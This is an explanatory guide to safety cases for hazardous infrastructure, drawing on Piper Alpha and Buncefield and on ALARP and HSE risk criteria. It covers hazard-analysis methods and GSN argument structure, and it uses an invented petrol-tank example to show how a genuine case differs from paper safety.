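# Safety cases for safety-critical infrastructure: how to build one, and how to tell a genuine case from theatre

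## What a safety case is, and what it means to call one theatre

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a hazardous system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear power stations, chemical plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, and in some of these industries British law forbids operating without one. The case is usually a large set of documents. The people who run the system need it to know which conditions they must keep to, and regulators and other outsiders need it to check the operator's reasoning.

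Engineers often quote a British defence standard's definition of a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". A case for a tank that holds diesel therefore does not cover the same tank once it holds petrol, which gives off flammable vapour at ordinary temperatures. In 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), rewrote *Safety cases*, its guidance for inspectors. The guidance keeps the structured argument and the evidence but adds that the case has to "justify nuclear safety during each lifecycle stage" of an installation. At the design stage the case will be mostly a statement of intent, but by the time the plant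 operates, ONR expects developed arguments supported by evidence.

An invented example of a petrol storage tank at a fuel terminal illustrates the next few terms. A pipeline fills the tank, and an automatic device is supposed to shut off the flow before the petrol reaches the top. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as petrol still flowing into a full tank. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Here, that means the chance that petrol spills over and its vapour ignites, and the number of people close enough to die. Two terminals can therefore share a hazard but differ greatly in risk if one is next to a housing estate. The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety and for its safety case, which here is the company that operates the tank. The company may pay a consultant to write the case, but it remains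 legally responsible.

The last term is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The dutyholder must keep reducing the risk until the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the terminal could remove much of the remaining risk by fitting a second, independent shut-off device for a modest sum, it would have to do so, even if its tank already compared well with others. It would not have to move to another county to remove a very small risk. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, traces the test to a 1949 coal-mining judgment in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, and must do the weighing before any accident happens. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*,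 adds that the burden of proof stays with the dutyholder. This is a large part of why operators have to write down an argument.

### Rules and goals

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who gave that lecture, opened it with a mining disaster. At Hartley Colliery in 1862, a broken engine beam blocked the only way out of the mine, and 204 men suffocated. Parliament responded two years later by requiring every seam to have at least two outlets. This is prescriptive regulation, in which the law specifies a measure, the operator carries it out, and an inspector checks that it is there. Under goal-setting regulation, the law specifies a result, and the operator must work out and justify how to reach it. For example, a British offshore regulation of 1995 requires "appropriate measures" to protect people on a platform from fire and explosion, without listing them.

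Rules have advantages. Cullen points out that firms know what the law expects of them, and that inspectors can detect breaches and prosecute them consistently. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the example of power presses, the machines that stamp metal. Regulations of 1965 required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a press after its tools were set and before anyone used it. Many people credited these regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, doubted that they would have done as much without active inspectors. Presses are numerous and much alike, and they injure people in much the same way each time, so a rule can include most of the lessons from past accidents.

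Large accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding, and Cullen thought history was unlikely to repeat itself exactly. Detailed rules also go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. The operator knows its plant better than any inspector will.

The operator also has the most to gain from finding the plant safe, which is the weak point of goal-setting. An inspector can see that a mine has only one shaft, but catching a bad argument takes someone who understands the plant, has time to read the argument and has the power to reject it. Wilkinson therefore counts a competent and independent regulator among the conditions for a successful regime.

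In practice the two approaches mix. Cullen himself wanted some detailed rules to stay in force offshore. Under the offshore regime, a safety case also becomes a kind of rule, because an operator that departs from the procedures in its own case can be prosecuted. Cullen described this arrangement as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

Safety cases have their longest history in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires an operator to hold a licence, and the standard licence conditions now require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The chemical industry followed after two accidents. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a plant in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 people on the site. Two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released highly toxic dioxin.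 The resulting European directive led to Britain's Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, which required manufacturers that handled certain dangerous substances to submit a written account of what could go wrong and how they controlled it. The regulator could press for improvements but did not formally approve the account, and neither the chemical regulations nor the nuclear licence conditions applied offshore.

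Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* describes how its operator, Occidental, added gas treatment to a platform designed for oil, and put the new equipment beside the control room and below the radio room and living quarters. The original design guarded against fire, and nobody properly reassessed the worst case when the gas plant brought a risk of explosion.

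On the evening of 6 July 1988, one of two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from the gas, was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its pressure relief valve, under a separate permit, and had almost certainly closed the opening with a metal plate, which they did not test for leaks. At about 21.45 the other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that maintenance on the first pump had not yet begun, but not that its valve was missing. The permit for the valve work was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade rather than location, and nobody had told the night shift about the valve at the handover. Most of the wreckage sank, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely cause, which was that the operators started the first pump and as little as 30 kilograms of condensate escaped through the loose plate. The condensate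 exploded at about 22.00.

The explosion led to an oil fire, and the fire pumps did not start. Occidental routinely switched them to manual when divers were in the sea, so that a sudden start could not suck a diver towards the intake. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. Smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching the pumps. Even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked many of the water nozzles, although Macleod and Richardson think that water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to delay their rupture. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into a shared export line, and some of it flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed the fire beneath those pipelines. The first pipeline burst at about 22.20, releasing about three tonnes of gas a second, and two more burst within the hour.

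Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea. Sixty-one of the 226 people on board survived, most by climbing down ropes or hoses or by jumping. In total, 167 people died, including two crewmen of a rescue boat. Smoke inhalation killed 109 of them.

The government published Lord Cullen's report on 12 November 1990. Summarising it in Parliament, the Energy Secretary said that failures of communication and weak management control lay behind the explosion, and that fewer of the men in the accommodation might have died if someone had told them to get out by whatever means they could (Hansard, 1990). Vielvoye (1990) reported the criticisms in more detail in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Occidental had safety policies and procedures, but its practice fell short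 of them. Its managers heard of no problems with the permit system, so they assumed it worked, even though a fatal accident in September 1987 had already exposed faults in it. Cullen called the government inspections of June 1987 and June 1988, the second of which took place weeks before the fire, "superficial to the point of being little use".

The report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. They centred on a safety case for every installation, in which the operator would show that its management system was adequate, that it controlled the major hazards, and that people had a refuge and a way off. Responsibility for offshore safety passed from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general regulator of workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations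 1992* (1995) states that the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and that after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its case. Barrell, who ran the new offshore division, stressed how far this went beyond the 1984 rules, which required chemical plants only to supply information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse the demonstration.

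From the start, there was a risk that a safety case would exist on paper but not be followed, like the permit procedure on Piper Alpha. Cullen tried to address this by requiring operators to audit whether people followed the management system, and the regulator to review those audits. People still dispute whether safety case regimes have made plants safer.

### Two ways for a case to be theatre

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, calls this "paper safety". In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he complains of a culture that pursues it at the expense of real safety. ONR reprints his list of the shortcomings of poor cases for its own inspectors. Some, such as excessive length and obscure language, are faults that a sound case might also have. Two are more fundamental.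 One is the self-fulfilling case, whose writers argue that the system is safe and never ask what might make it unsafe. The other is the case that is left on a shelf and not used.

A safety case can be called theatre if its conclusion would have been the same whatever the evidence showed, or if nothing in the design or operation of the system depends on it. Either failure can occur without the other.

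Suppose the company that runs the petrol tank hires a consultant to show that the tank is safe. The shut-off device fails several of its tests. The consultant moves the results to an appendix and adds that staff would notice the rising level anyway. The conclusion would have been the same if the device had passed every test. Staff may still follow every instruction in this safety case in their daily work, but it gives no reason to believe that the tank is safe.

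A favourable conclusion is not a sign of this failure. Nearly every case that reaches a regulator finds the system safe, because an honest operator that discovers a problem fixes it before submitting. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator, while preparing its case, found long stretches of pipework with no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent some £6 million on modifications, so the favourable conclusion followed from changes that the evidence had prompted. Wilkinson's example of a gas platform is more troubling. Its main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters, and a numerical risk assessment was used to argue that no modification was warranted. Good engineering practice suggested otherwise, and the platform eventually got stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and an automatic system for releasing the pressure. Perhaps the analysts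 would have reported a worse number had they found one, but an outsider who sees only the finished calculation can hardly tell.

Suppose instead that the terminal's engineers do careful work, but nobody acts on their case. They test the device, look hard for ways it could fail, and conclude that the tank is safe as long as staff repeat the test at a stated interval. The regulator reads the case and files it. The terminal's maintenance planner has never seen it and follows the manufacturer's leaflet, which sets a much longer interval. The evidence supports the conclusion, but the case has not made the tank any safer. In Wilkinson's experience, accidents happen mostly because operators fail to meet the standards they set in their own safety cases.

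A case can be free of both faults and still be wrong. Engineers have plenty of data on how often ordinary valves fail, but much less on the very large, individually made shutdown valves at gas terminals and on offshore platforms. A team might use the ordinary figures in good faith, openly state its assumption that they apply to the large valves, and base its inspection schedule on that assumption. The large valves might then turn out to stick far more often. The case would be false, and people could die because of it, but it would not be theatre, because a report of sticking valves would have changed both the conclusion and the schedule. A facility's accident record, even one with years without an accident, is therefore poor evidence of whether its safety case is theatre.

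## Setting the scope, the risk target and the list of hazards

Before a company collects evidence for a safety case, it has to decide what the case covers, who owns it, how much work the hazard deserves and how much risk is acceptable, and then list what could go wrong. It can bias the conclusion at any of these steps, even if it reports every test result accurately.

### What the case covers and who owns it

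ONR expects a case to define its scope: the facility and activities it covers, its boundaries, and any conditions or time limits on its validity. For the petrol tank, the scope might be receiving petrol by pipeline and storing it in this tank, for up to 200 fills a year, during normal running and maintenance. Filling the tank from a ship would then need further analysis, because different people would control the flow through different valves. So would 400 fills a year. The Process Safety Leadership Group warned in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) that the number of fills can rise for commercial reasons without anyone noticing that this undermines the risk assessment. Industry, trade unions and regulators formed the group after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005 and the vapour exploded.

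The easiest way to reach a favourable conclusion is to draw the boundary of the case so that it excludes an awkward hazard. The terminal does not control the pumps at the far end of the pipeline. If its case stops at the inlet valve, the terminal can ignore the possibility that the pipeline company keeps pumping after being asked to stop, which the Process Safety Leadership Group lists among the causes of overfilling. The pipeline company may assume in its case that the terminal will shut its valve, and then neither case covers the accident. Two neighbouring platforms similarly kept pumping after the fire on Piper Alpha began, and their oil fed it.

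A safety case can legitimately leave something out if it states the exclusion and where someone else deals with it. Overflow is only one way a tank can kill people. Its floor or wall can also fail, and the group expects the operator to evaluate such failures before it considers the site's risk assessment complete.

The company owns the case in law, but someone inside it has to own it in practice, and ONR would normally give that authority to the people directly responsible for safety. ONR expects them to understand the case's assumptions and to be able to act on work that contractors have done for them. If one of the shut-off devices fails on a Saturday night, the terminal manager should know what the case requires without ringing the consultant who wrote it. ONR also expects the case to disclose any use of artificial intelligence in its text or analysis, and the dutyholder to check what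 the AI produced.

The Ministry of Defence advises contractors not to write a safety case in isolation from the users. In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, Inge, Gardner and Brooking describe cases written this way by consultants with little access to the design or the crew. The consultants report on a finished product, and their report may reflect neither the designer's good safety work nor the hazards people meet in service.

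### Starting while the design can still change

Work on a defence safety case begins at the concept stage, while the project is still setting its requirements. ONR similarly wants confidence, before construction starts, that the physical layout will allow safe operation. Both start early because many of the best ways to reduce risk are cheap at the design stage and very expensive later.

The terminal's site office is an example. For an explosion like Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group recommends assuming that everyone within 250 metres of the tank dies, unless they are in a building designed to withstand the blast. Beyond 400 metres, it puts a typical person's chance of death at zero. While the terminal is still a plan, placing the office 450 metres from the tank instead of 150 may cost little more than some extra road and cable. Once the office is built, moving it means building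 another. Waiting until then is the only reason the company can argue, perhaps correctly, that the expense would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

ONR lists an ALARP argument "bolted on" after the decisions among the symptoms of a poor case. Its inspectors look for a record of the options. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), ONR asks dutyholders to start with the safest option and document every alternative they considered. They should prefer removing a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. A reviewer can check the date on the record, because a comparison written after the company ordered the steel probably had no influence on the choice.

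Many plants are decades old, and their owners cannot redesign them from scratch. ONR still expects them to compare the plant with modern good practice and to look for partial improvements. Starting early also makes an unwelcome finding easier to accept. The Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid outcome of a safety case, and wants projects to discover it before they have spent too much on a design that will never be adequate.

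### How much work the hazard deserves

According to the Ministry of Defence, a safety case may range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence. Nobody can judge how much work a hazard needs without knowing something about it, so the Ministry starts with a short exercise in which a team lists what the system has to do and brainstorms the hazards that may arise. The results are too rough to show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but the project can use them to decide where to look more closely.

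The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took a similar approach in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. COMAH is the set of regulations for sites that could have a major chemical accident. HSE expected deeper analysis the closer a risk came to being intolerable, from qualitative judgement for the lowest risks to full numerical risk assessment for the highest.

More elaborate analysis is not always better. The Process Safety Leadership Group points out that simple methods make up for their crudeness with pessimistic assumptions, and so need less supporting evidence. A detailed model may need specialists in human error or the spread of vapour, and its many assumptions are harder to keep true over the years.

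In practice the effort often goes to the wrong places. Inge and colleagues, two of whom work for the Ministry's procurement arm, frequently see long reports on minor equipment that poses very little hazard, while investigations of accidents to complex systems keep finding problems that were missing from the safety case. Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings includes cases that give trivial and catastrophic hazards equal treatment. If the tank's case has four pages on slippery stairs and four on an explosion, a manager with an hour to read it will have a poor idea of which hazards matter most. Inge and colleagues would write one generic argument for a whole group of the simplest items, which frees scarce safety engineers to work on the rest. They warn that a template is useful only if someone fills it with checked details. A claim that "documentation" controls a hazard, for example, should name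 the document, and someone should confirm that it contains the right instruction.

### How much risk is acceptable

British regulators started publishing figures for tolerable risk after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines, so that the public and Parliament would have something to debate. HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and for the risk of death to an individual it suggests these boundaries:

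| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, so a building firm could have been far worse than its competitors and still stayed under the limit for workers. HSE also acts on some risks below the broadly acceptable level. The public's annual risk of dying from a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE kept enforcing the rules firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

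Individual risk also doesn't measure how many people could die at once. HSE therefore adds a criterion for large accidents, based on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. The risk from a site is intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years.

None of these figures replaces the ALARP duty, which ONR treats as separate. A company whose risk is already below one in a million would still fail to meet that duty if it had not made a reasonable improvement.

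Suppose the company sets a target for the petrol tank of at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years. This figure, like all the tank's figures, is invented. The target limits how often an accident happens, not a given person's risk of death, so it isn't directly comparable with HSE's table. If the tank met the target, a worker close enough to be killed in one in five such explosions would face a risk from it of at most 1 in 500,000 a year. The company would have to add the worker's risks from everything else on the site before comparing the total with the table.

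The Process Safety Leadership Group's matrix does fit accidents of this kind. An explosion expected between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years is broadly acceptable if it would kill one person. If it would kill between 2 and 50 people, it is tolerable only if the risk is ALARP. So if several people work near the tank, the company must keep looking for improvements even after it reaches its target.

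A target for one tank can also make a large site look safer than it is. Ten tanks that each just meet the target would together produce a fatal explosion about once in 10,000 years. The group recommends assessing each tank individually, but notes that a site with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment of the total risk.

The company can now compare its target with the rate of dangerous events. Operators fill the tank 200 times a year and stop each fill at a set level. About 1 fill in 1,000 runs past that level, which gives 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 dangerous events a year, or one every five years. The target is 20,000 times lower. Suppose the company has by now fitted the second shut-off device, so that two automatic shut-off devices, or trips, back up the operator. The trips have to provide most of the reduction, and the rest comes from the fact that not every spill explodes or kills someone.

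### Looking for the hazards

The estimate of 0.2 events a year may be too low if the list of causes behind it is incomplete. An HSE research report reviewed a sample of overfill studies and found that they had not identified the causes comprehensively, so they may have underestimated how often the protective devices would have to act. Engineers have several systematic methods for finding causes.

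Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team works through the plant one section at a time. For each section it states what should happen, such as petrol flowing into this tank at a planned rate until someone stops it. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". "More" combined with "flow" prompts the team to ask what could make the tank fill too fast, what would follow, and what protection exists. Many combinations turn out to be harmless. A few rows for the tank might look like this:

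| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More level: petrol rises past the stop level | The gauge sticks, or the operator overestimates the room left | The tank overflows | Both trips | Find out whether the trips share a valve or power supply |
| More flow: the tank fills faster than planned | Another site on the pipeline stops taking petrol | The tank is full before the operator expects it | Checks during the fill; both trips | Test whether the trips close the valve in time at the highest flow |
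| Other than: petrol flows to a different tank | Someone opens the wrong valve | A tank that nobody is watching overflows | That tank's own trips | Have a second person check the valves before each fill |
| Late: the flow stops too late | The pipeline company misses the request to stop | The tank overflows | Both trips | Agree in writing how the pipeline company confirms a stop |

HAZOP suits plants in which something flows, and it finds human errors as well as broken equipment. Because the team usually considers one deviation at a time, it can miss accidents that need two or three failures together. It can also miss dangers from outside the section being studied, such as a fire at the tank next door.

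In failure modes and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the late 1940s, the analyst lists each way a component can fail and traces the effect. If the tank's level gauge goes blank, the operator will probably notice and stop the fill. If it sticks at half full, the operator will keep filling. The method is thorough about single failures and especially good at finding silent ones, such as a seized trip that nobody discovers until it is needed. It is weak on combinations of failures, and it misses hazards that can arise when every part is working, such as someone sending petrol to the wrong tank.

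A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. For the tank, the event at the top is an overflow, which happens only if a fill runs past its stop level and the first trip fails and the second trip fails. In the next layer down, the fill runs past its stop level if the gauge sticks, or the operator misjudges the level, or the pipeline company keeps pumping. This "and" and "or" structure shows which combinations of events are enough to cause the accident. It also shows when the same item appears on several branches. If both trips depend on one valve, for example, a fault in that valve can disable both. But the analysis can't begin until somebody has thought of the accident, and the tree will omit any cause that nobody thinks of. Simple trees also handle timing badly.

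Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because many accidents in complex systems happen without anything breaking. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls the process, which commands they give and what information they get back. The analyst then checks four ways each command could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, giving it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

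The command to close the tank's inlet valve may never come, or it may come after petrol has reached the rim. An operator may reset the trip and reopen the valve before finding out why it closed. Giving the command can also do harm, because a valve that shuts quickly against a long moving column of petrol can send a pressure surge back up the pipeline and burst it. An analyst who thinks of the trip only as protection could easily miss this. The next step in STPA is to ask why someone would act unsafely. For example, an operator who has seen three false alarms this month has a reason to reset the fourth. STPA is good at finding such problems between people, software and equipment. It does not estimate how often they happen. Its results also depend on the diagram, and even a team that draws an excellent one could learn little about rust in the tank floor.

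The methods overlap, but each starts from a different description of the plant, so it makes sense to use more than one on a serious hazard. All of them give poor results if the description is wrong, so operators and maintainers have to take part. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants each study to rest on what people actually do, which may differ from what the designer or the managers intended. Some operators, for example, set an extra alarm to warn them that a fill is nearly finished. The operator is supposed to watch the level, with the alarm as a backup, but over the years may come to wait for the alarm. That leaves one safeguard where the analyst has counted two. The drawings would not show this habit, but the operators could probably describe it.

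### The hazard log

The team's findings go into the hazard log, the running record of each hazard, its controls and its status. *Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure in ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, would have a project start the log at the earliest stage and keep it for the life of the system. An entry for the tank might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: petrol continues to flow into a full tank |
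| Accident sequence | The tank overflows, a vapour cloud forms and ignites, and the explosion kills people nearby |
| Frequency and target | 0.2 fills a year run past the stop level; at most 1 fatal explosion in 100,000 years |
| Controls in place | Two automatic trips (owner: maintenance manager) |
| Controls planned | Second-person valve check (owner: shift supervisor); written stop procedure with the pipeline company (owner: terminal manager) |
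| Status | Open: nobody has tested the trips at the highest flow, and the pipeline company has not signed |
| Evidence needed to close | Test report, signed procedure, record of staff training, ALARP justification |

This entry names owners for the controls rather than for the hazard. ASEMS recommends this because one hazard usually has several controls, carried out by different people, and only the person with overall authority for safety answers for all of them. The entry also separates existing controls from those the company only plans to introduce, because a planned control, such as a valve check that the supervisor has not yet written into the shift instructions, does not protect anyone yet.

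A hazard should stay open until someone confirms that every action on it is complete. If a team decides that a hazard is out of scope or not credible, it should close the entry and record why, but never delete it, so that an auditor can reopen the question years later.

The common abuse is to close hazards by assertion. For example, someone changes H-07 to "closed: trips fitted" because the submission is due on Friday. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose warnings ONR reprints, describes how this spreads to the safety case. The case claims that the company has dealt acceptably with all the identified hazards and refers the reader to the log, but the log only lists them as closed. Neither document explains how each control addresses its hazard. A reviewer can check for this by asking for the evidence behind a few closed entries.

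### Why nobody can prove the list complete

HSE expects dutyholders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because considering every conceivable hazard, which the law does not require, would create a great deal of useless work. But what people can foresee depends on what they already know, and Buncefield showed that an experienced industry could still have much to learn about a familiar hazard.

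Engineers had long known that a petrol tank could overflow. Before 2005, according to the Process Safety Leadership Group, they would have expected the spilled petrol to form a pool and give off a limited amount of vapour, with the likely result being a fire that might kill one person on the site. They had not recognised how much vapour forms when petrol pours over the rim and breaks into droplets as it falls. At Buncefield, about 300 tonnes overflowed before the vapour ignited. The cloud had spread up to 250 metres from the tank, and the blast pressure inside it reached at least twice atmospheric pressure. A careful hazard log from 2004 would have listed overfilling, but with a pool fire as the consequence instead of a vapour cloud explosion.

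A company can still give good reasons to think its list is nearly complete. It can show that it used several methods, involved operators and maintainers, and compared the results with accidents and near misses at similar sites. It can also ask a second team to search independently. If that team finds many new hazards, the first list was poor. If it finds none, either the list is close to complete or both teams have the same blind spot, as any two teams studying a petrol tank in 2004 probably would have. More searching makes a shared blind spot less likely but can't rule it out. For the tank, the company can therefore honestly claim only that it has controlled every hazard it identified, and it should explain how it searched.

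## Building the argument from claims to evidence

By this stage the terminal may have a lot of evidence, including test reports for the two trips, inspection reports on the tank floor and training records. Some projects hand such a collection to the regulator without explaining what it shows. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, calls this "evidence without argument" in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Reviewers then have to reconstruct the argument themselves, and it may not be the one the company intended.

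### What an argument adds to the facts

Safety engineers have several notations for setting out their reasoning. As Richard Hawkins of the University of York explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), all of them build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s. Toulmin described the parts of an argument whose conclusion is probable rather than certain.

Suppose the terminal claims that the first trip will stop the flow if a fill runs too long. The grounds, which Toulmin called data, are the facts that support this claim, such as a report that the trip closed the valve in every test last year. The warrant is the reason for thinking that the grounds support the claim. In this case, the warrant is that a trip that works in a test will also work in a real fill. The warrant may need its own support, or backing, such as a procedure showing that the technician lifts the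 sensor's float just as rising petrol would. A qualifier indicates how strong the conclusion is, as in "the trip will very probably work". A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would be false despite the grounds, such as petrol arriving faster than it did in the tests.

Test results alone provide only grounds. Suppose the technicians tested the trip by pressing a button that sends a signal to the valve and bypasses the sensor. Their report would be accurate, but a trip with a seized float would have passed every test. More reports of the same kind would not help, because the weakness is in the warrant. If nobody has written the warrant down, a reviewer may not think to ask how the technicians carried out the test.

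### Notations and plain prose

ONR expects a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, the argument is the reasoning that justifies it, and the evidence is the body of facts behind both. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard, has an element for each. A large claim usually rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. At each step, an argument element explains why the smaller claims or evidence are enough to support the claim above them, much as Toulmin's warrant does.

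Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York devised in the early 1990s, has more elements:

| Element | Symbol | Content | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Each trip stops the flow before petrol reaches the rim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argument over each hazard in the log |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The results section of the trip test report |
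| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information the reader needs to interpret a claim | Up to 200 fills a year |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the writer leaves unsupported | No single fault disables both trips |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Company policy sets this risk target |
| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond | A sign that the writer has not finished this branch | Attached to a claim that still needs a test |

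An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs to its context, assumptions or justifications. A context or assumption applies to everything below the claim it is attached to, so a limit of 200 fills at the top also applies to the evidence at the bottom. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A strategy only describes the reasoning. If deleting a strategy would remove a step from the argument, the writer has hidden a claim inside it, where nobody will ask for evidence.

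A company can also write the argument in ordinary prose. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) favours diagrams unless the writers can overcome the weaknesses of text. Not every engineer writes clearly, cross-references interrupt the reasoning, and two people can take different arguments from the same paragraph. SCSC maintains the standard for GSN, a diagram notation, so it is not neutral, but readers of long technical reports will recognise these problems. However, a shift supervisor may not know the symbols in a diagram, and Tim Kelly warned that an impressive diagram can make people overconfident.

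ONR tells its inspectors to look at whether logical argument, supported by evidence, demonstrates safety, and not to insist on any particular approach or notation. This fits the purpose of its latest rewrite, as described in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR merged two older guides to remove unnecessary detail, and it wants safety cases to be practical documents that operators use.

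### The petrol tank's argument

SCSC's standard includes Kelly's six-step method for building an argument from the top down. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, and defines any terms the strategy introduces. Carrying out the strategy produces smaller claims, and the writer repeats these steps for each one. In the last step, the writer attaches evidence to each claim that is simple enough for evidence to support directly.

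The top claim should state what the company ultimately needs to show. "The tank has two trips" would be a poor choice, because it skips the question of whether two trips are enough. An argument for the tank might look like this, with three hazards standing in for a longer list:

- Top claim: The tank is acceptably safe for receiving petrol by pipeline and storing it.
  - Context: Up to 200 fills a year, during normal running and maintenance. "Acceptably safe" means at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years, with the risk ALARP.
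  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the log, then over the total risk, possible improvements and the search for hazards.
  - Claim 1: Overfilling causes at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years.
    - Strategy: Follow the accident from the late stop to the explosion.
    - Claim 1.1: At most 0.2 fills a year run past the stop level.
      - Evidence: Records of past fills.
      - Assumption: Future fills will go much like past ones.
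    - Claim 1.2: Each trip, working alone, stops the flow before petrol reaches the rim.
      - Evidence: None yet. Nobody has tested the trips at the highest flow.
    - Claim 1.3: When a fill runs past the stop level, the chance that both trips fail is at most P.
      - Evidence: Test and failure records for each trip.
      - Assumption: No single fault disables both trips.
    - Claim 1.4: The chance that an overflow explodes and kills someone is at most Q.
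      - Evidence: Site layout, controls on sources of ignition, and records of who works nearby.
  - Claim 2: The terminal finds corrosion in the tank's floor and walls before it causes a leak.
    - Evidence: Inspection reports.
    - Assumption: The metal corrodes no faster than it has so far.
  - Claim 3: The pipeline withstands the pressure surge when a trip closes the valve.
    - Evidence: Surge calculation.
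    - Assumption: The valve closes no faster than in the calculation.
  - Claim 4: All the hazards together cause at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years.
    - Evidence: A calculation that adds up the risks.
  - Claim 5: No further reduction in the risk is reasonably practicable.
    - Evidence: A dated record of the options the company considered.
  - Claim 6: The company searched for hazards with several methods, and a second team found no serious hazard missing from the log.
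    - Evidence: Records of both searches.

The top-level inference is that the tank is acceptably safe if all six claims are true. This inference would fail if a serious hazard was missing from the log because both teams had overlooked it, or if the terminal moved to 400 fills a year, which is outside the context. The argument needs claim 4 because the risks from several hazards, like those from several tanks, can each meet the target but exceed it when added together.

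Claim 1 follows from claims 1.1 to 1.4 by multiplication. The rate of fatal explosions from overfilling is 0.2 × P × Q a year, so to keep it at or below 1 in 100,000, P × Q must be no more than 1 in 20,000. The calculation is valid only if P is the chance that both trips fail on a fill that has already gone wrong, which may be higher than on an ordinary day. Suppose the gauge that the operator reads also feeds the first trip. If the gauge sticks, it causes both the operator to let the fill run on and the first trip to fail. An estimate of P based on tests from days when the gauge worked would be too low.

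Evidence can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Records of past fills support claim 1.1 only if operators logged the fills they stopped late that didn't cause a spill. An inspection report supports claim 2 only if the inspectors examined enough of the floor to find the worst corrosion. The surge calculation applies to a particular valve, so it no longer supports claim 3 if that valve is replaced with one that shuts faster. The record supporting claim 5 must date from before the company made its choice.

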